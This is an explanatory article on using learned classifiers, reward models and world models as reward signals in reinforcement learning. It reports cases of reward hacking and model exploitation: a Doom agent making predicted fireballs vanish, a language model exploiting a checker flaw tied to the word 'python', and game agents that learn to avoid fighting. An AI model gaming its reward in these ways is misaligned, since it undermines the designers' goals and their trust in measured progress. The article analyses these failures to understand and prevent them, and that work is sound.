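# Using a learned world-model's predictions as a reward signal: how the idea works and where it breaks

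## What it means to reward an agent with a model's prediction

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a number called the reward. Engineers usually write the rule that computes this number by hand. They can instead train a separate model to predict whether the outcome they want has occurred, and use its prediction as the reward. Roboticists do this with models that score camera images, and chatbot developers do it with models of human preference. This avoids a difficult programming task, but it also lets the program earn reward from outcomes that the model wrongly scores as successes.

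Suppose someone asks a household robot to put a cup on a shelf. The robot is the agent. At each moment it receives an observation, in this case a camera image, and takes an action, such as moving its gripper two centimetres to the left. It chooses actions using its policy, which in modern systems is a neural network. One run of the policy, from the first movement to the last, is a rollout. The training algorithm compares rollouts and adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more likely.

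Nothing in this procedure is specific to cups, so the designers have to convey everything they want through the reward. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical hand-written reward for moving a bowl, which combines the distance between the bowl and a plate with a condition that the bowl rests on the plate with the gripper open. Engineers need a separate system to locate the bowl and the plate before they can compute this reward, and they need a new rule for the next task.

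A learned evaluator replaces the rule. The evaluator is a model whose output, used as the reward, indicates how far the target state (the cup standing on the shelf) holds. In robotics it is often a classifier that takes in an image $s$ and outputs the probability $p(e \mid s)$, where $e$ is success. *SERL* (2024), a software suite for robot learning, defines the reward as the logarithm of that probability, $r(s) = \log p(e \mid s)$. The reward is 0 when the classifier is certain of success, about −0.7 when the probability is 50%, and about −4.6 when it is 1%. An evaluator that outputs a score, often learned from people's comparisons or from success labels, is called a reward model. With either kind of evaluator, the proxy reward, which the agent trains on, is distinct from the true reward, which measures what the designers want.

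### The training loop

Training starts with labelled images of the cup. Images of it on the shelf are labelled as successes, and images of it on the table, on the floor or in the gripper as failures. The choice of failures matters a lot. *PAKT* (2026), a method for teaching robots tasks such as inserting memory chips, uses about 1,500 success images and 3,000 failure images for each task, and deliberately includes near-misses among the failures. Here, a near-miss might be the cup tilted against the shelf's edge. The engineers fit the evaluator to the labels and then measure its accuracy on labelled images that they held back.

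Next, the engineers train the policy. The robot makes attempts, the evaluator scores the images, and the algorithm shifts the policy toward whatever raised the score. This saves people from having to label every attempt. Afterwards, someone has to check where the cup is, because training raises the score whether or not the robot is getting better at the task. If the score is high but the cup is on the floor, the engineers can label the new images as failures, retrain the evaluator and repeat the process.

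In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) compared a fixed classifier with a retrained one on a real robot arm. The robot had three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and sliding a book into a gap on a shelf. The team supplied 80 success images for each task. With a classifier trained only once, the robot failed all ten trials of every task. With the full method, it succeeded in all of them after 90 minutes to four hours of practice. The full method kept adding images from the policy's own attempts to the classifier's examples of failure. At intervals, it also showed a person the highest-scoring recent image and asked whether the task was done, which took between 25 and 75 yes-or-no answers per task. The team chose the highest-scoring images because only those can be false positives, images that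 the classifier scores as successes when the task isn't done. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but such a large difference on all three tasks is hard to attribute to luck.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour and fitted a reward model to the answers while the agent was still learning. When they gathered comparisons only at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. The reward model had learned from the clumsy play of an untrained agent and was now scoring different play. A difference between the situations a model trained on and those it now has to handle is called distribution shift. A policy in training constantly causes distribution shift because its behaviour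 is supposed to change.

### What the evaluator reads

In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator scores what the agent observed. The robot moves, the camera records the result, and the classifier scores the image. The classifier is the only learned model that can be wrong about the outcome. But the agent can learn only from real attempts, and *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), an overview of the field, lists their drawbacks: they wear out robots, some mistakes can't be undone, and a laboratory has a limited number of robots to run in parallel.

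So the evaluator can score predicted futures instead. A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen next from the agent's observations and actions. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a probability distribution over the next several states, given the present state, the actions the robot is about to take and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf". The policy trains inside these predictions, and the evaluator scores the predicted images. Both the world model and the evaluator can now be wrong. If the world model wrongly predicts that a cup released beside the shelf will settle on it, then dropping cups earns reward, however good the evaluator is. Behaviour that does well only because the world model predicts its consequences wrongly is called model exploitation.

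The remaining option is for the evaluator to read the world model's internal state, the list of numbers in which the world model summarises the situation. *Dream to Control* (2019), which introduced an agent called Dreamer, trains a reward model on those numbers. Dreamer also uses predicted futures, so its policy can improve without consulting the real environment at every update, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Reading the internal state does not require predicted futures, however, because an evaluator could also read the internal state of a world model that is following a live camera. The internal state may contain facts that the current image lacks, such as the presence of a cup that the robot has just set down behind a vase. But a person cannot look at a list of numbers and label it a success, so the labels have to come from situations that people can check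 in some other way.

### Why learned evaluators are attractive

People can recognise many outcomes that they cannot define. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is not clear how to write a reward in terms of a robot's sensors. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) base a research programme on the assumption that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. Where that holds, a person can train an agent to do things the person can't. They note exceptions, such as a bare yes-or-no answer, which may be no easier to check than to work out unless an explanation comes with it.

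Labelling also takes little work. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. For their Atari games, they estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

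A learned score is also available at every step. If the cup robot earns reward only when the cup is already on the shelf, it may make thousands of attempts without earning any, leaving the algorithm nothing to reinforce. A classifier's output often rises gradually as the cup gets closer, so the algorithm can reinforce partial progress.

Large pretrained models now make some of the data collection unnecessary. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) trains no reward model. Instead, it gives a general video-language model the footage so far and a statement that the robot has completed the task, then uses the log-probability that the next word is "True" as the score. Using these scores to decide which parts of human demonstrations a robot should imitate most closely raised success rates on six real tasks. In the best case, the robot succeeded ten times out of ten, compared with seven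 for ordinary imitation.

That last result puts little optimisation pressure on the scores, because the robot still learns by copying people. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on real robot videos and conclude that the strongest are good enough to rank finished attempts and filter data. They found none good enough for step-by-step rewards, which are more demanding because the policy optimises against the score. They argue that an evaluator must be more accurate when it is under more optimisation pressure.

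### Why a high test accuracy is not enough

An evaluator that passes every good plan for getting the cup onto the shelf and wrongly passes 1% of bad ones has a test accuracy of about 99%. We could use it to pick the good plans from a large number of candidates.

| Plans tried | Good plans, all passed | Bad plans passed | Chance that a passed plan is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | about 10 | about 50% |
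| 100,000 | 10 | about 1,000 | about 1% |

The evaluator is the same in both rows, and so is its accuracy. Only the rarity of good plans has changed. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of candidates is good and the evaluator wrongly passes a share $\epsilon$ of the bad ones, the fraction of passes that are false is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language models solving mathematics problems. To check the pattern, human experts re-marked solutions that an automatic checker had passed. Passes were less reliable on harder problems, where it took more attempts to get both a pass and a fail. When it took two attempts, 28% of the passes were wrong, compared with 35% at three or four attempts and 49% at five to eight.

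More searching can therefore do harm even when computing is free. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows this for programs that pass their tests but contain subtle bugs. When the penalty for a buggy program is four times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models in the study, even with free computing. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) likewise shows in theory that the tolerable rate of false positives shrinks as the easy finds run out, so a fixed error rate that was safe early on can become unsafe later. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirms on three sets of programming problems that the same checker's false-positive rate also varies with the accuracy of the model writing the programs.

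Training a policy is also a search of this kind, but the problem is worse because training pushes the policy toward errors, whereas those in the table turn up by chance. The algorithm treats a high reward the same way whether it comes from an error or a success. Suppose the classifier gives 0.97 to a cup standing squarely on the shelf and 0.999 to a cup held in front of the lens so that it appears to be on the shelf. The algorithm will favour the second. Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve the true reward, or that reduce it. Over-optimisation is training past the point where the true reward peaks and begins to fall. Researchers have since measured this rise and fall in language models. A more capable agent might also interfere with the camera itself, which is called tampering.

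The kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of language models that train on automatic checks. In one, researchers flipped the rewards on a random 40% of the questions, and the model still climbed from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed at 30%. In a different study, researchers planted a single flaw that made the checker pass any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy could learn to exploit this flaw because, unlike random errors, it consistently rewarded the same word.

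False negatives, successes that the evaluator rejects, usually do less damage than false positives, which reward the robot for stopping in the wrong place. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) injected both kinds of error into the rewards of a goal-reaching agent and found that false positives hurt learning far more. If the classifier misses the cup whenever it stands at the left end of the shelf, the robot can still learn from successes at the right end.

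The engineers also measured test accuracy on the wrong set of images. These show behaviour from before training, and the policy behaves differently as it trains. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

A common precaution is to limit how far the policy can move. KL divergence measures how far a trained policy's behaviour has moved from that of the policy it started as:

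$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability of behaviour $x$ before training and $\pi(x)$ is its probability afterwards. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. If the starting policy passes once in 100 attempts, and training makes it pass every time without altering anything else, the divergence is $\log 100$, about 4.6. If it starts by passing once in 10,000 attempts, the divergence is about 9.2. Rao and colleagues prove a similar lower bound, in which the divergence needed to learn a behaviour grows with the logarithm of the number of tries it took to find it.

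Designers can subtract a multiple $\beta$ of this divergence from the reward $R$. The best policy then gives each behaviour a probability proportional to $\pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$, which is its original probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Avestimehr and colleagues study a related penalty for a model that retrains repeatedly on its own accepted outputs. A fixed starting point keeps the model's drift bounded, but without one the advantage of early accepted outputs can compound from round to round.

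The formula also shows that, with a pass-or-fail evaluator, the penalty doesn't improve the ratio of real successes to false ones. Two behaviours with the same score get the same factor, so the ratio stays what it was in the starting policy. If the starting policy produced a hundred false passes for every real one, about 99% of passes are still false under the best policy with the penalty, at any value of $\beta$.

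## An agent trained inside a learned model of a video game

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs in a video game. They built a learned model of the game from recordings, trained the agent entirely inside that model, and then ran it in the real game. The agent earned reward for every step it survived, and during training the model determined when the agent died, so the reward was the model's prediction of survival.

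Researchers now train agents inside learned models on a much larger scale. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes Dreamer 4, which trains a Minecraft agent inside a video model learned largely from recorded play. The 2018 system is small enough to follow in full, and its agent exploited its world model in ways visible on the screen.

### How the experiment worked

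The game is a scenario called Take Cover in VizDoom, a version of the shooter Doom for AI research. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. A run lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute. The scenario counts as solved when the player survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 runs.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of a policy that moved at random. They used these recordings to train an image compressor, with about 4.4 million parameters, that reduces each frame to 64 numbers. They then trained a recurrent network, with about 1.7 million parameters, to predict the next frame's 64 numbers from the current ones, the player's move and a memory that the network carries from step to step. The network also outputs the probability that the player dies on the next frame. A run inside the model ended when that probability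 passed 50%.

The controller, which chooses the moves, has only 1,088 parameters, one weight for each of the 64 numbers that describe the current frame and the 1,024 numbers in the recurrent network's memory. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results, and the sum determines whether the player goes left, stays or goes right. Ha and Schmidhuber set the weights by artificial evolution. They tested 64 sets of weights at a time, each in 16 runs inside the model, and generated the next 64 from the sets that kept the player alive longest.

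### The fireballs that vanished

In early attempts, evolution produced a controller that relied on two tricks that don't work in the real game. In some runs, its movements kept the model's monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, its movements made the fireball disappear.

Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons for this. First, the model was trained on recordings of random play, so its predictions were unreliable in situations that random play seldom reaches, and a controller selected for survival could end up in those situations. Second, the controller reads the recurrent network's memory, which serves as the game engine's internal state. A human player sees only the screen, but this controller could respond to the hidden state and steer it toward values that produce no fireballs.

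Ha and Schmidhuber made the tricks harder to use by adding randomness. The recurrent network outputs a probability distribution over next frames, and the program draws one frame from it. When a setting called the temperature is low, the program nearly always draws the most likely frame, and raising the temperature makes it draw unlikely frames more often. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and ran each controller 100 times in the real game.

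| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random policy | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fire, whatever the player does. On most frames the most likely outcome is that no monster shoots, and the program almost never samples anything else at this temperature. Almost any controller then survives to the end, so evolution can't distinguish better controllers from worse ones. The evolved controller scored 193 in the real game, slightly below the random policy's 210. That gap is small relative to the spread of the scores, so the controller had probably learned nothing useful rather than something harmful.

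At a temperature of 1.15, fireballs moved less predictably than in the real game, and the player sometimes died for no visible reason. Noise at every step is likely to break a trick that needs the model's memory to pass through an exact series of values, but avoiding fireballs still works. The controller trained at this temperature survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game, where the best score on the public leaderboard was 820. At 1.30, the model was so erratic that good dodging often failed too. This gave evolution less useful feedback for improving the controller, and the score in the real game fell to 753.

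Randomness of this kind slows learning but does not bias it, much as random errors in a reward do less harm than a consistent flaw. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) proves that reward noise that averages to zero leaves the expected direction of each training update unchanged, and that the noise's effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows.

The designer still has to choose the temperature using scores from the real game, where 1.15 is best. Scores inside the model fall steadily as the temperature rises, so a designer who relied on them would choose 0.10, the worst setting in the real game.

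### When model and reality rank policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by reversals of this kind. Let $T$ be the real transition model, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and let $T'$ be the learned one. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average when the world follows $T$. The two transition models are exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

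$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

Suppose policy $\pi$ earns more reward than $\pi'$ in the real world but less in the model. Training inside the model can then replace $\pi$ with $\pi'$ and make real performance worse.

A simplified survival game shows how little error this takes. The player earns 1 for each step alive and nothing after death. One policy always moves left and the other always moves right. In the real game, moving left is safe and moving right kills the player with a probability of 1% per step. The learned model reverses this, predicting that moving right is safe and that moving left kills the player with a probability of 1% per step.

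As is usual in reinforcement learning, future rewards are discounted. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, here with $\gamma = 0.99$. A player who never dies collects $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 1/(1-0.99) = 100$. A player who runs the 1% risk at every step collects $1/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.99)$, about 50.3.

| Policy | Value in the model | Value in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 50.3 | 100 |
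| Always right | 100 | 50.3 |

The model's probabilities are off by one percentage point per step, so it would score very well on next-step prediction. But training inside it would still select the policy worth half as much.

Larger errors can be harmless if they don't affect the ranking of candidate plans. Wang (2026) points out in *Learning from World Feedback* that a model still ranks plans correctly if it is wrong by the same amount about each one. In Wang's experiments with a simulated robot, training the world model on 400 episodes instead of 25 cut its prediction error by a factor of 3.4 but hardly changed the robot's reward. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is safe to train an agent in.

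### Why a reversal almost always exists

The definition of exploitable models follows an earlier one for rewards. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues keep the world fixed and compare a proxy reward with the true reward. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because it scores some outcomes of different value equally but never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

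Both papers prove that reversals are almost unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, meaning that it contains some policy and all the policies that differ from it slightly in their action probabilities. For world models, the theorem also assumes that the model and the real world do not rank all policies identically, and that neither gives every policy the same value. Under these conditions, the model always ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order.

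The proof uses small changes to a policy. One direction of change raises the policy's real value fastest, and another raises its value in the model fastest. If these directions differ at all, some change raises the value in the model and lowers the real value. The policies just before and after that change form a reversed pair. To avoid this, the two directions would have to match at every policy in the neighbourhood. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement throughout one neighbourhood extends to all policies. The model would then rank every policy correctly, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

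The result also holds for the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid it. It also holds for policies that choose actions almost deterministically.

The theorem establishes only that a reversed pair exists. Training may never encounter it, and the reversal may be tiny. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about their own definition, which they call arguably too strict. For instance, it counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, such as a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely.

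*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and counts reward hacking only when training on the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. If random play is the base policy in VizDoom, the controller trained at temperature 0.10 falls just below that threshold, scoring 193 against 210 for random play. The controller trained at temperature 1.00 scored 868, so it would not count as reward hacking even if it used some tricks inside the model.

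Every case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking. If the learned model ranks two policies in the wrong order, one can keep the real world as it is and construct a wrong reward that favors whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one. But some cases of reward hacking can't be turned into model exploitation. For example, if the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, a designer can reward the wrong button, but a wrong prediction of what happens after the press can't change the ranking of the policies.

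The two problems also differ when the designer considers only a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it and still distinguishes between some policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their proof needs, which excludes certain degenerate lists, and shows that world models have no matching guarantee. In its counterexample, one policy earns the reward at every step, one never earns it, and one earns it some of the time. Every world model ranks these three in the same order, so no safe model can rank them differently. This case is harmless because no model can get the order wrong, but it rules out a general theorem. The paper leaves open which finite lists do allow such a model.

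### How far ahead a model can be trusted

Designers can tolerate small reversals, and the size of a reversal depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In the survival game, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 changes the two values from 100 and 50.3 to 10 and about 9.2. The wrong policy still ranks first under the model, but the resulting loss in value is much smaller.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* turns this into a guarantee. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest reversal the designer will accept, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference (in total variation distance) between the model's next-state probabilities and the real ones, which is 0.01 in the survival game. The effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of steps that matter. No pair of policies can be reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ in both the model and the real world as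 long as the effective horizon is at most

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, this safe horizon is 11 steps when $\delta = 0.01$ and 101 steps when $\delta = 0.0001$. Looking about ten times further ahead therefore requires a model about a hundred times more accurate. A simpler and slightly more cautious rule is to keep the horizon below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

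If the effective horizon is roughly 2,100 steps, the length of a full VizDoom run, and the designer accepts reversals of up to 100 steps of survival, the formula requires $\delta$ to be about 0.000024, or one part in 42,000. A model learned from images of random play is unlikely to be nearly that accurate. The guarantee covers the worst case, though, so a model that fails to meet the requirement may still be useful. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller, trained at temperature 1.15, did transfer to the real game. The theorems also assume finite numbers of states and actions, so they apply to the learned model of VizDoom only by analogy.

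### Shorter rollouts and uncertainty penalties

One obvious way to stay within the safe horizon is to use the model for only a few steps at a time. Earlier methods fixed the length of rollouts in advance, while *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) ends a rollout when the model becomes uncertain. *Dream-MPC* (2026) plans a short way ahead and replans after every action. Its predicted rewards stayed close to the actual ones when it swung up a simulated two-part pendulum, so there was little sign of exploitation, but the test covered only that task, with ten episodes for each of three training runs. Short rollouts also leave out later consequences, so the agent needs another estimate of its long-term reward, which can also be wrong.

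Another common fix is to keep the agent away from situations that were rare in the model's training data. Engineers train an ensemble, a group of world models that learn from the same data but start from different random weights. The models' predictions tend to disagree more where data was scarce. A method called MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward in proportion to this disagreement, and another called MOReL stops a rollout when the disagreement passes a threshold.

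This can work outside simulation. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* reports a method that uses an ensemble to estimate uncertainty while training policies from recorded data. Run on physical robots, these policies outperformed ones trained without the uncertainty estimates.

The penalty relies on the model being uncertain where acting is dangerous. Wang tested this with a simulated robot that crosses a ten-metre arena containing eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot uses lidar to measure distances along 32 beams. At each step, a planner uses the world model to predict the results of 50 action sequences, each ten steps long, and picks the one with the lowest cost. Wang kept the world model and planner the same and added different warning signals to the cost. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

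| Weight on the signal | Ensemble disagreement | Learned collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to nearest obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising disagreement within the ensemble raised collisions from 26% to 34%, while signals tied to the environment lowered them to between 1% and 14%. Disagreement was highest in open space, where the ensemble had little data. It was low near moving obstacles the robot had already detected, because their effects were easy to predict. So the penalty pushed the robot out of open areas and into narrow gaps.

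This is a workshop paper on one main simulated environment. With 200 episodes per setting, chance could plausibly explain the eight-point rise, but not the difference between 34% and 1%. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and where a small change in movement can turn a safe path into a crash. In smoother, fully visible settings, uncertainty penalties work more as intended.

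The signals from the environment still depend partly on the world model, because the planner uses it to predict where the robot will go and then measures the distance from there to the obstacles the lidar has detected. The collision predictor is also a learned evaluator, but Wang trained it on about 50,000 examples labelled with whether a collision actually followed. It also evaluated only 50 plans at a time, and choosing among 50 plans is much weaker optimisation than training a policy against the predictor.

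Disagreement can also mislead when the world model predicts its own internal state, as Dreamer's does. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on four simulated control tasks. When a rollout started in an unfamiliar state, the predictions tended to drift back toward familiar ones. The ensemble's predictions then agreed with one another, even though they no longer matched what would really have happened. Where the familiar states had high rewards, the model overestimated the reward. In a comparison model that predicts physical quantities directly, the errors grew visibly and disagreement grew with them. Berger and colleagues describe their evidence for the drift as qualitative, but the drift means that low disagreement late in a rollout is weak evidence that the rollout is accurate.

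### Fresh data from the real environment

Ha and Schmidhuber recommended a different remedy for harder games: run the trained agent in the real game, add the recordings to the model's training data, and repeat. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) applied this method to a battle game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The policy trained only inside a learned model, in rollouts of 1,400 steps, while comparable agents usually train in rollouts of 15 to 20.

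At first, training kept collapsing. The policy rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to eight or fewer within four to six updates. The fall showed up in kills and deaths in real games, because the policy was learning to stop fighting, but not in any measurement inside the model, including the predicted reward. The model gave too much reward for safely gathering experience points, and the training reward also included a penalty for dying, so avoiding fights scored well in training.

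The world model predicted the right number of fallen towers on its original training data, but 1.79 times the real number on the policy's own games. Kieto retrained it continuously on the policy's latest real games, which brought its predictions to within 16% of the real number. With the rest of the method unchanged, this raised the policy's win rate in real games by 9.2 percentage points.

Kieto also added a KL penalty that kept the policy close to the version with the best record in real games. In a separate test, the KL penalty alone prevented the collapse. Removing the penalty for dying only delayed the collapse by about ten updates. With all of these changes, the policy won 70.2% of 600 real games from one side of the map, up from 33.7%. It won none from the other side, where the game's built-in opponent also loses every match against itself.

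The method used about 46,000 real games, most of them to decide which version of the policy to keep. Playing that many games is practical on a computer, but running that many trials on a physical robot would be very slow. The final policy reflected the model's remaining errors. The model reproduced only 17% of real stuns (attacks that briefly disable an opponent), and heroes died far too rarely in its predictions. The policy won by taking towers, and its heroes hardly ever fought as a group.

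### Repairing a model by asking which prediction looks real

When real data is too expensive or dangerous to collect, people may still be able to recognise a bad prediction. In *RENEW* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy propose showing a person two predicted events and asking which is more physically realistic. A person judging realism would reject a run in which an agent passes through a maze wall, while someone judging success might prefer it because the agent reaches the goal sooner.

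The method adjusts the world model so that it gives the preferred events a higher probability. If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a sequence of events $\sigma$, the method treats the chance that a person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ as

$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0) - \ell(\sigma^1))}}.$$

Training raises this probability for the choices people actually made. To save labels, RENEW asks mostly about situations in which an ensemble disagrees.

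Bhamidipaty and colleagues first trained models of mazes on a small set of recorded moves. These models predicted 84% to 88% of moves correctly, depending on the size of the maze. With 1,600 preference labels, RENEW raised this to 94% to 97%, while the same number of labels on randomly chosen situations raised it to 90% to 93%. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the original model and random selection made it worse. However, building a model from scratch with preferences was very inefficient, taking about a million labels to reach an accuracy comparable to training on 1,000 recorded moves.

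A program that knew the true outcome supplied every preference in these experiments, so the results don't show how well the method copes with human mistakes. In two tasks with continuous motion, choosing questions by disagreement did worse than choosing them at random under one setting and better under another. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the repaired models, and did not train an agent inside one to see whether it still found exploits. RENEW looks for errors where the ensemble's members disagree, so it would probably miss the kind of error Berger and colleagues found, where the members agree on a wrong prediction.

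## Rewarding behaviour that a video model finds likely

An evaluator can also learn from recordings of a task done well, without labels for success or failure. In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023) trained a video model on recordings of experts. Their method, VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards), then rewarded an agent at each step according to the probability the model assigned to the next frame of the agent's video. In the VizDoom experiment, the learned model replaced the game. VIPER's model, by contrast, only scores what happens in the real environment, so the remaining question is whether likely frames show the task being done well.

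### How VIPER computes the reward

Let $x_t$ be frame $t$ of the agent's video. The reward is

$$r_t = \ln p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k},\dots,x_t) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}.$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability that the video model gives the frame that came next, and $k$ sets how many earlier frames the model receives. The parameters $\theta$ stay fixed while the agent trains. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the first term adds up over an episode to roughly the log-probability of the whole video. The second term is an exploration bonus with weight $\beta$.

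A separate network first compresses each 64-by-64-pixel frame into an 8-by-8 or 16-by-16 grid of codes. The video model predicts these codes one after another, as a language model predicts words, and the reward uses the codes' probabilities instead of the frame's. The model doesn't take the agent's actions as input, so it can learn from video alone.

The reward includes the bonus because the most probable video may not look like a typical one. Escontrela and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but it almost never occurs. An agent that maximised only log-probability would produce heads every time.

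A better aim is for the agent's videos to have the same distribution as the model's. If $q$ is the agent's distribution over videos and $p$ the model's, the KL divergence between them splits into two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)] - H(q).$$

Making this small requires both a high average log-probability and a high entropy $H(q)$, meaning that the agent's videos vary. VIPER approximates the entropy term with standard exploration bonuses, one of which rewards the agent for reaching situations where the predictions of an ensemble of world models differ. On the control tasks, the agents' behaviour collapsed when $\beta$ was 0 and improved when the two terms had equal weight.

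### How well the agents did

The experiments covered 28 simulated tasks: 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, where simple bodies balance, walk or reach; seven Atari games; and six robot-arm tasks from the RLBench benchmark. For the control tasks and the games, the experts were agents trained on the true reward. The team recorded 1,000 runs per task and kept the best 50 for each control task and the best 100 for each Atari game. For the arm, a motion planner with access to the exact position of every object generated 100 demonstrations per task.

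Escontrela and colleagues compared VIPER with agents trained on the true reward and with AMP (Adversarial Motion Priors), which trains a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the agent for fooling it. On the control tasks, VIPER scored slightly below the true-reward agents, which also received exact positions and speeds, while VIPER had only images. VIPER came close to the true-reward agents on Atari and beat them on the arm tasks, where the true reward arrives only after a long series of correct actions but VIPER gives some reward at every step. VIPER also beat AMP, whose results on the control tasks dropped sharply when one classifier had to cover all of them.

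These results come from three training runs per task. The method also doesn't yet save anyone the work of writing a reward, because the control and Atari recordings came from agents that already had one.

To test whether the reward works for unseen combinations of robot and task, the team trained one video model on 23 tasks done by a Sawyer arm and 30 done by a Franka arm, with 20 tasks in common. They then tested it on a Franka arm handling a saucepan, a combination missing from the training videos. The model assigned a higher likelihood to expert videos of this task than to random movement, and an agent trained on the reward learned the task. Because both the arm and the kind of task were familiar, the test gives little evidence about how the reward would work with entirely new arms or tasks.

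### When doing nothing is the most likely video

On the arm tasks, the first video models gave high likelihoods to videos in which nothing moved, and agents trained on their rewards rarely touched anything. Escontrela and colleagues suspect that the frame rate was part of the cause. The expert arm starts slowly, so neighbouring frames in the recordings are nearly identical, and the model learns that the next frame will probably look like the last.

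This example uses invented probabilities to illustrate the effect. An arm has 20 steps to lift the lid off a saucepan. While the arm is at rest, the model gives a probability of 0.9 to an unchanged next frame and 0.05 to one in which the arm starts to move. Once the arm is moving, each correct frame gets 0.5, because the model can't predict exactly where the arm will be. Lifting the lid takes ten steps, after which the arm holds it still and each frame gets 0.9 again.

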